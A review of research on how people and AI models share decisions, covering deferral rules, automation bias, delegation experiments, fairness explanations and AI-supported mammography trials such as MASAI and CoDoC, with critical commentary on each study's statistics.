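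They also support this explanation with an exploratory analysis, but this evidence is weaker. In the skewed groups, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong. In the mostly smooth group, this would happen even if each answer were independent of the last. Long runs there consist mainly of "smooth" answers, so the next change is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong when nine images in ten are smooth. With independent answers, the accuracies in the table would make a change correct about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. Participants may also have judged each galaxy against the others they had seen, so that a fairly smooth one looked rough among very smooth ones.

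The paper's example of an airport screener suggests the opposite effect, in which people miss the rare class. Earlier research on visual search found this pattern, including among airport screeners and in mammography. The galaxy participants were lay people who didn't know how common each class was, while a radiologist knows that most screening scans are clear. A designer therefore can't assume that a skewed selection will affect professionals in the same direction. The galaxy participants' accuracy stayed steady over the 150 images, so tiredness doesn't explain the result.

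### Telling people that the model has deferred

What people know about a deferral can also change their answers. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online participants to look for animals in 80 photographs from wildlife cameras. The researchers chose photographs that a model had deferred, half of which it would have classified correctly. Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions: with no message, with a message that the model had deferred, with the model's prediction, and with both the message and the prediction.

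Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral message alone. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people took. The deferral message raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points and the prediction lowered it by 2.4, on average across the arrangements.

Showing people the model's predictions did harm because incorrect predictions affected their accuracy more than correct ones did. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and an incorrect one lowered it by 8.7 points. With effects of this size, showing the prediction helps only if the model is correct on more than 63% of the cases it defers. This model was correct on 58% of the photographs it deferred, before the researchers balanced the sample.

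The imbalance arose partly because people and the model tended to misclassify the same photographs. Without seeing the model's prediction, people correctly classified 66% of the photographs that the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. They already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so its correct predictions could fix fewer of their mistakes. Formulas that treat people's errors as unrelated to the model's would therefore overestimate the benefit of combining the two here.

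*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a more complicated kind of deferral with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. The clinician chose a treatment for each condition that seemed to be present.

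Every clinician decided three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's score for every condition in the other six cases, and 134 to see only some of the scores. In place of each withheld score, the screen showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold the prediction.

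| Arrangement | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians deciding for themselves still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when no AI was involved. They may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, although each of them had to confirm beforehand that it was not. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other conditions.

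The unaided cases always came first, so the comparison with them isn't randomised. The randomised comparison between the two AI groups shows almost identical rates of missed treatments. The system also had information about which predictions were wrong, which no real rejector has.

Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message helped, while Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more treatments after seeing one. The wildlife model deferred on a whole photograph, whereas the medical model deferred on one condition and still gave scores for others. Both experiments contradict the assumption that a person responds to a deferred case as if no AI were involved. The message's effect also depends on the type of error, so a system that represents a clinician by a single accuracy would not capture the shift from unneeded treatments to missed ones, which Jabbour and colleagues think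 may be more harmful.

### Confidence and satisfaction

A rejector can affect both how people feel about their work and how well they do it. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 196 online participants to three groups. Each person classified 20 distorted photographs into sixteen classes, such as bears and boats. Two groups received photographs that a model had delegated because it predicted that people would do better on them, but only one of these groups knew about the delegation. The third group received a random selection.

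| | Delegated photographs, people informed | Delegated photographs, people not informed | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Belief in own ability (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |

The informed group and the model together would reach 80.0% on the full set of photographs, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. This supports learning to defer, because the model had learned from other people's answers which photographs suited people, and new participants did well on them.

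However, the random group saw different photographs, many of which were harder for people, so the 17-point difference in accuracy does not show that delegation made anyone better at the task. The effect of knowing about the delegation, measured by the difference between the first two groups, was only 0.8 points and not significant. With about 65 people in each group, the true effect could still be up to about five points, so this result doesn't conflict with the 3.5-point gain from the deferral message in the wildlife experiment.

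Hemmer and colleagues argue that delegation increased people's belief in their own ability, which improved both satisfaction and performance. When they adjusted for this belief, the difference in satisfaction between the informed and random groups fell from 0.34 to 0.05, but the difference in performance fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 correct answers out of 20. The researchers measured the belief after the task, so people may instead have felt more capable because they had just done well on suitable photographs.

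The gain in satisfaction probably depends on the rejector's rule. The rule in this experiment selected photographs that people were good at judging. A rule that defers whatever the model finds uncertain may send people cases that nobody can judge reliably, as in the wildlife experiment, where accuracy was about 60%. A hospital that wanted satisfied radiologists would therefore need to know which cases its rejector selects, which the constant-cost model does not describe.

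In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI before a session finished it more confident in their output (correlation 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with their use of AI (0.53). Their comfort had no significant relationship with the graded completeness or validity of their work, but the significance levels correspond to only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Measuring output quality alone would also miss discomfort like that of one designer, a novice at the task who distrusted AI and felt uncomfortable asking it to do something they could not do themselves and so could not check.

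### When people choose what to delegate

The person can also take the rejector's role and decide which cases to hand to the model. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared delegation in both directions, in classification experiments with an AI that was more accurate than people. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI delegated cases to the person, but not when the person delegated cases to the AI.

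People were willing to delegate but had difficulty judging their own abilities. In an earlier working paper from the same project, Gupta and colleagues (2019) report that participants appreciated the AI's support and diligently tried to follow a delegation strategy they were given. However, according to *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a summary of a talk on the research, people often failed to recognise which images were hard, and so delegated the wrong ones.

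The benefit of delegating depends on how well people can tell which cases are hard for them, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the images are easy and half are hard, a person is right about 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and the AI is right about 80% of both. If the person keeps the easy images and delegates the hard ones, the pair is right 85% of the time. If the person can't tell them apart and delegates a random half, the pair is right 75% of the time, which is worse than the 80% the AI would achieve by deciding everything.

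*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated less when they were more confident in themselves and more when they thought the AI was accurate. Each factor still predicted delegation when the analysis included both. Bansal and colleagues assumed that people weigh much the same factors when they decide whether to accept advice or solve a case themselves. But their model also assumes that people correctly estimate their own accuracy, and the experiments of Fügener and colleagues suggest that people can't do this for hard cases. A rejector that learns from checked decisions may therefore predict a person's mistakes better than the person can.

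### Advice on every case

In many systems, the model gives advice on every case and the person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. MIT Sloan (2024) called the paper the first large-scale meta-analysis of when such combinations are useful.

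Because the experiments used different tasks and scores, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
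| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, people better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, gave better results than decisions between fixed options. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the size of any gain there is uncertain.

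The benefit of pairing people with an AI depended most on which was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

The bird result contradicts the simplest model of advice, in which people always give their own judgement the same weight. With a fixed weight, a human-AI pair could not beat both the person and the AI if, as Donahue and colleagues assume, its loss on each type of case lies between theirs. People must have relied on the AI more where it was better, or combined its information with their own. On the hotel reviews, the AI was 18 percentage points more accurate than people alone, while the pair was 14 points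 more accurate, so people lost some of the AI's advantage by overruling it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The AI in these experiments dates from mid-2023 at the latest. Models have since improved greatly and now outperform people on more tasks, so the losses in the last row may be more relevant than before. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so an average is a weak predictor of the result in any one workplace.

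Neither explaining the AI's answer nor stating its confidence made a significant difference to whether the person and the AI together outperformed each of them alone. This is a problem for theories in which a person compares the model's stated confidence with their own accuracy. The division of labour made no significant difference either. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis provides strong evidence about advice. Its evidence about deferral is very weak, because only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Those three gave a g of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

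### Professional skill and experience with AI

The type of participant also made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. The experiments included doctors, students and crowd workers, but they did different tasks with different models, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a novice and an expert used the same system.

Jabbour and colleagues provide a closer comparison because all their clinicians did the same task. They grouped participants by training and by prior use of a clinical decision support tool. The figures are percentage-point changes from each group's own decisions without AI.

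| Group | Participants | Accuracy, predictions shown | Accuracy, predictions withheld | Missed treatments, predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 191 | −10 | −8 | +11 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66 | −18 | −5 | +10 |
| No previous use of such tools | 181 | −12 | −9 | +13 |
| Previous use of such tools | 78 | −9 | 0 | +2 |

Wrong predictions harmed decisions more among clinicians with shorter medical training, but the length of training made little difference to the increase in missed treatments after a deferral. Previous experience with such tools seemed to affect that increase more. If this pattern is real, a designer would need to know a doctor's experience with AI as well as her medical training to predict how she will respond to a deferral message.

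The evidence for the pattern is limited. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance, and only about 40 of the experienced users would have been in the group with withheld predictions. Experienced users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians, so their experience with AI may not have caused the differences.

Bondi and colleagues also gave their wildlife survey to two specialists. The deferral message improved both specialists' accuracy, but their results under the four arrangements otherwise differed somewhat from those of the online participants. Two people are too few to show how expertise changes the effect.

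A better test would follow the same people as they gain experience and find out when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Nearly all involved classification or prediction, such as screening baggage, sorting recyclable waste or forecasting basketball games. Laboratory experiments without feedback mostly measure how people use a system in their first hour with it, while a hospital or a moderation team would use one for months.

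### Correcting the model's mistakes

In active learning, people correct the model rather than decide cases for it. Theorists usually treat these corrections as labels and ignore how making them changes people's opinion of the model. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, studied those opinions using a simulated system that marked human faces in photographs and whose accuracy was always 80%.

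In the first experiment, 107 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. Some only stated whether the system was right, while others also corrected its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces. In half of the conditions, the researchers told participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, although it never changed.

Compared with people who only marked answers right or wrong, those who corrected the boxes thought the system had changed for the worse. The paper's summary also reports lower trust and lower estimates of accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect. In every condition, people's estimates of the system's accuracy fell from the first round to the last.

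The results differed when people worked with text. The system identified the subject of textbook passages and highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, and some participants could change the highlighted words. The type of feedback had no significant effect, and people thought the system became more accurate over time, although it did not. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an obvious error makes the error memorable, whereas choosing important words feels more like teaching the system one's own view.

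Katt and Kaski's model of a strategic user depends on what the user believes about the system. These experiments show that such beliefs can drift in opposite directions for different tasks, even when the system stays the same. The experiments don't show that people gave worse corrections as a result.

### Bias and unequal reliance

People who receive advice can treat groups unfairly because their own judgements are biased or because they follow the same advice more readily for one group than for another. Ge and colleagues showed in theory that such unequal reliance can make decisions less fair even if the model is fair.

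Green and Chen (2019) studied people who used a risk assessment model to make decisions about loans and pretrial detention. According to Bondi and colleagues, people were biased and did not properly account for the model's performance, no matter how the researchers presented its predictions. These findings contradict any model of a human decision-maker that assumes people weigh advice by its accuracy and treat groups alike.

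In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a model's bias would make people's decisions fairer. They recruited 48 US residents, twelve each of black men, black women, white men and white women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles combined a criminal record from the COMPAS data with a name and photograph. The researchers gave each group of candidates the same mix of criminal records and the same rate of reoffending, so participants had no statistical reason to treat the groups differently.

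Every participant made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order of these conditions varied. The recommendations were right exactly half the time for every group, and the researchers generated the charts at random. They calculated each participant's absolute difference in accuracy between black and white candidates and between men and women.

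| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the separate calculation in the last row shows that luck could also explain the result. Someone who is equally likely to be right about every candidate will still do better on one group than the other by luck, and an absolute difference counts this as bias. Luck has more effect with eight decisions than with 32, because only four of the eight concern each race and a single extra mistake creates a gap of 25 points. An unbiased person with 60% accuracy would therefore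 appear to become fairer across the three conditions, by about as much as the participants did.

Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation before the experiment and found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. But the observed gaps are no larger than those expected by chance, so they provide little evidence that participants were biased at the start or that the charts helped. Equal numbers of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem. Averaging signed gaps would also have avoided it, because chance differences in opposite directions would cancel out.

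The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% alone to 63% with the charts, but this result is also hard to interpret because the share is unstable when someone denies parole to only a few candidates. The charts lowered the system's average usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

Participants agreed with 59% of the plain recommendations and 57% of those with charts, a difference that was not significant. Since the recommendations were unrelated to whether candidates reoffended, people who ignored them would have agreed about half the time. The advice therefore seems to have influenced people even though it contained no information, which conflicts with models that assume a person knows how accurate the advice is.

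The paper reports this agreement for all candidates together, so it doesn't show whether people relied on the advice more for one race. The experiment was large enough for a rough test, because detecting a difference between 50% and 60% agreement takes about 390 decisions per group, and the participants made 384 for each race with the plain recommendations. A direct measure of unequal reliance would compare how much recommendations to grant parole changed decisions about black and white candidates, and do the same for recommendations to deny it.

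## Medical screening: reading records and clinical trials

Screening programmes keep unusually complete records. One or two radiologists read every mammogram, and follow-up shows within a few years which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore run a model over old scans, combine its outputs with the stored readings, and estimate how a given division of work between the model and radiologists would have performed. Such estimates assume that radiologists would have read the scans the same way if a model had selected them, an assumption that clinical trials don't need.

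### Dividing a fixed amount of doctors' time

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied retinal photographs from people with diabetes. The task was to decide whether each patient needed to see a specialist. Several doctors had graded each test image separately, and a grade agreed after discussion served as the correct answer.

Let g(x) be the model's expected error on image x, and f(x, k) the doctors' expected error when k of them read it. With a budget of B readings, the hospital chooses which images to leave to the model and how many readings to give each of the others:

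minimise Σ g(x) over the model's images + Σ f(x, k) over the doctors' images

subject to total readings ≤ B

The optimal deferral rule for a single person treats their accuracy on a case as fixed. Here the hospital can raise accuracy by having more doctors read the case. Suppose it has 300 images and its doctors can do 300 readings in total. If the model handles 200 images alone, three doctors can read each of the remaining 100. If each doctor errs on 10% of these, a majority vote errs on 2.8%, provided their mistakes are independent.

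Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict the model's errors and another to predict whether doctors would disagree with each other. They used disagreement as a proxy for the doctors' error rate, although it can't reveal a mistake that every doctor makes. The system then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions.

Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the model alone about 4%. The best division of images between them reached about 3.5%, even though the doctors were less likely to err than the model on only about 5% of the images. Ranking images by the model's uncertainty alone also beat doctors alone and the model alone, but by less, so predicting the doctors' errors seems to have helped. Ranking by the actual difference in error did much better. No real system could match that, because it uses the correct answers, but it suggests that better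 predictions would help.

The improvement from 4% to 3.5% comes from both better routing and extra readings of the difficult images. *MAMMO* (2018) separates the effect of routing from that of the number of readings by comparing two ways of choosing which 428 of 1,000 mammography patients go to a classifier, with radiologists reading the other 572.

| Who reads | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
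|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read all 1,000 | 120 | 36 | 42 |
| Classifier reads all 1,000 | 61 | 95 | 33 |
| Classifier reads a random 428 | 93 | 63 | 45 |
| Classifier reads 428 chosen by the system | 120 | 36 | 41 |

The last two rows use the same number of radiologist readings, so the 27 extra cancers found come from choosing the patients well. Compared with radiologists reading everything, the system needed 43% fewer readings and had almost the same accuracy.

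### CoDoC: learning when to trust a score

Hospitals often buy diagnostic models that they can't retrain because of regulatory or commercial restrictions, so the classifier and rejector can't be trained together. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) presents CoDoC, a rejector that works with an unchanged model. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinicians' decision, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease.

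CoDoC maximises a weighted sum of sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity, with weights λ and 1 − λ. At a score where the model would answer "cancer", deferring changes the result only if the clinicians would clear the patient. The advantage of deferring is therefore

(1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom clinicians clear) − λ × (share of all ill patients who have this score and whom clinicians clear)

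Suppose that, in one range of scores, clinicians would clear 2% of all healthy patients and 1% of all ill ones. Deferring these cases raises specificity by two points and lowers sensitivity by one. The system should defer them if sensitivity and specificity have equal weight, but keep them if λ is 0.8. The same reasoning applies to patients whom clinicians would flag at scores where the model would answer "clear".

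Cancer is rare in screening, so these shares are hard to estimate. The training set for the British mammogram rejector had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many pairs of score thresholds would do equally well on the training set but differently on new patients. CoDoC spreads each past case over nearby scores, which gives a smooth estimate and usually a clearer boundary.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the system on the stored mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

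| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

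The last arrangement beats ordinary double reading on both measures. The paper's summary reports a 25% reduction in false positives and a 66% reduction in clinicians' workload, although the rounded specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by only about a fifth.

The paper's claim that CoDoC with a single reader is more accurate than double reading, for 15% of one reader's workload, is also weaker than it sounds. In the version tuned for specificity, sensitivity was 3.2 points lower than with double reading, which means about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. The study counted a loss of up to five points as "non-inferior".

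The tuberculosis experiments used chest X-rays from Bangladesh and five commercial models. CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the models while maintaining sensitivity. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the model's score could have produced a significant improvement.

CoDoC represents the clinicians as a group whose accuracy depends on the model's score, so it doesn't distinguish one radiologist from another. The clinicians in the records had never worked with CoDoC, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the tests as exploring "hypothetical medical settings".

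### What radiologists do with a model's probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw a model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model did not use. The reference answer came from the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

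The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy, reducing the average distance from the reference answer by 4%. This is direct evidence that side information can be useful and that radiologists know how to use it.

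Advice had opposite effects on different cases. It helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the model was unsure. Someone who combined the evidence correctly might gain nothing from an uncertain prediction, but should not get worse on average. To find out what radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to their answers:

log(reported odds) = b × log(strength of the model's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

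The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is 4 if a prediction like this one is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. A person who combined independent evidence perfectly would have b = d = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the model much too little weight.

The radiologists also treated the model's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of illness at 20% and the model's evidence has a strength of 4. If that evidence is entirely new, the correct probability is 50%. If the model has reacted to a shadow that the radiologist already took into account, the correct probability may still be 20%. The fitted equation gives 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. Radiologists can therefore give a model too little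 weight on average and still be misled when its evidence repeats their own.

These errors explain why dividing cases between the model and the radiologist may work better than giving the radiologist the model's advice. When the model is confident that a condition is absent, its advice helps the radiologist, but the model alone does better still. When the model is unsure, the radiologist does best without advice. A radiologist with advice is therefore the best choice in only a few cases.

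Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the model for one finding, airspace opacity, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the model should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, mostly without the model's advice. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with advice.

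Nobody has run this divided system. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues gives reason to doubt that radiologists would judge selected cases as they did here, and Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that delegation may change how difficult people expect their cases to be. Another limitation is that the advice came from CheXpert, a 2019 model that gave only probabilities.

### Which radiologists benefit

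Average results could hide a group of radiologists for whom AI advice works well. If a hospital could identify them from their training or career, it wouldn't need a long record of each person's decisions. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether such characteristics predict who benefits, using 140 radiologists from the same experiment and 15 diagnostic tasks. They measured the benefit of advice as the reduction in each radiologist's average error, on a scale from 0 to 100.

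The benefit ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points. After adjusting for measurement noise, radiologists in the upper half gained 0.47 points on average, while those in the lower half lost 0.36. Yu and colleagues then tried to predict each radiologist's half from three facts that 136 of them had reported: whether they had more than six years' experience, whether they specialised in chest radiology, and whether they had used AI tools.

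None of the three reliably predicted the benefit, separately or together. The half with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points and the other half gained 0.09, but the uncertainty around each figure was about 0.3 points, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Splitting experience at the median also discards the difference between seven years and thirty. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a review of a different kind of breast imaging, likewise found no significant improvement from AI assistance among junior or senior radiologists.

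Yu and colleagues also asked whether less accurate radiologists gained more from advice. They measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, because a radiologist who misreads a scan in a momentary lapse looks less skilled than she is, and will probably read the same scan better next time with or without advice. With separate sets, the relationship between skill and benefit was not significant. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but false relationship appeared.

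The accuracy of the advice mattered much more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the model's probability was within 20 points of the reference, but rose by 16.8 points when the probability was more than 80 points off.

A later reanalysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), did find a pattern among individuals. It used all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration, the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy. For a radiologist who is right 88% of the time, the gap is two points if their average confidence is 90% and ten points if it is 98%.

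Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured these traits on other patients. The outcome was the change in the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers. With advice, this percentage rose from 90.1% to 90.6% on average.

| Traits in the analysis | One standard deviation more accurate | One standard deviation better calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 points (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.01 points (p = 0.96) |
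| Both | −0.69 points (p = 0.005) | +0.49 points (p = 0.026) |

Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more, and among equally accurate radiologists, so did those whose confidence matched their accuracy. One plausible explanation is that people with many mistakes to correct benefit most if they know when to doubt themselves. Looking at either trait alone hides the pattern, because the more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated.

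The finding is still tentative. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, meant to match the one that Yu and colleagues used, both relationships had the same direction but neither was significant. The calibration result was also not significant with two other measures of confidence. Martin did not preregister the analysis and had co-written the earlier study that first reported the pattern in other participants.

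If this holds, a hospital would learn more from a radiologist's checked decisions and stated confidence than from her CV. It could collect both before introducing any AI. But these studies concern who benefits from advice, which is little help in deciding which cases a rejector should send to a given person.

### The mammography trials

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a complete system of AI-supported reading on women attending routine screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The control group had standard double reading. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and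 two read those scored 10.

The software assigned each mammogram either one or two human readings (k = 1 or k = 2 in the notation of Raghu and colleagues). Its rule used the risk of cancer but no prediction of how accurate the radiologist would be.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later results of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading for radiologists. That reduction leaves about 1.12 readings per mammogram instead of two, so about one in eight mammograms had a second reader.

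Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't prove that the programme works better. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

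| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It did not show a reduction, and Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), said the study was not powered to do so. The higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

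With groups of about 53,000 women, the figures for detection and interval cancers correspond to roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Some of the other 64 or so extra cancers may be ones that a later screening round would have found, and some may be harmless. Chance could also account for part of the difference. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks real benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would be stronger evidence.

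The trial also shows why retrospective estimates need testing. In the study of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer, but the trial estimated only a 12% reduction in these cancers. A high score doesn't mean that the tumour was visible, that the software marked the right place, or that a radiologist would have acted on it. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, tried to account for visibility and location by having two radiologists review earlier mammograms from 429 women with interval cancers.

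### Routing, information and fewer readings

According to Lund University, the software in MASAI both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas for them. The routing rule explains why there were fewer readings, but removing a second reader can hardly increase the number of cancers found. The marks and scores probably helped readers find the extra cancers, perhaps along with closer attention to high-risk mammograms. The trial can't show how much the routing and the marks each contributed, because no group had only one of them.

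Two other studies kept both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading. The software could not have affected the radiologists' first readings, so any gain in detection came from the additional opinion.

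In the German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists read mammograms with software that labelled those it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist cleared one it classified as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert and showed the area of concern. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, so the number of readings did not fall, but the labels could help them spend less time on normal ones.

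| Study | Radiologists per mammogram | AI output shown during reading | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two | Scores and marks | Yes |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two | None | No |
| PRAIM | Two | Normal labels and alerts | No |

In PRAIM, the detection rate was about 18% higher with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was about 20% higher, which implies a recall rate about 2% lower. Information alone may thus improve detection without more recalls. But radiologists chose when to use the software, so the mammograms they read with it may have differed from the others, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers measured.

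The better results in mammography don't contradict those of Agarwal and colleagues. Their radiologists received probabilities for several chest conditions, whereas the mammography software marked places on the image. A mark can make a radiologist look at something she overlooked, which is easier than working out how far to adjust a probability. The studies also differed in the disease, the software and the number of readers, so this explanation is untested.

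### Results by patient group

Gommers and colleagues reported that the improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began.

A consistent improvement can leave an existing gap unchanged. If sensitivity rose from 65% to 72% for women with dense breasts and from 80% to 87% for others, both groups would gain seven points, but the programme would be no closer to equalised odds. The outcomes listed for the final analysis include specificity only for all women together, and no results by ethnicity or income.

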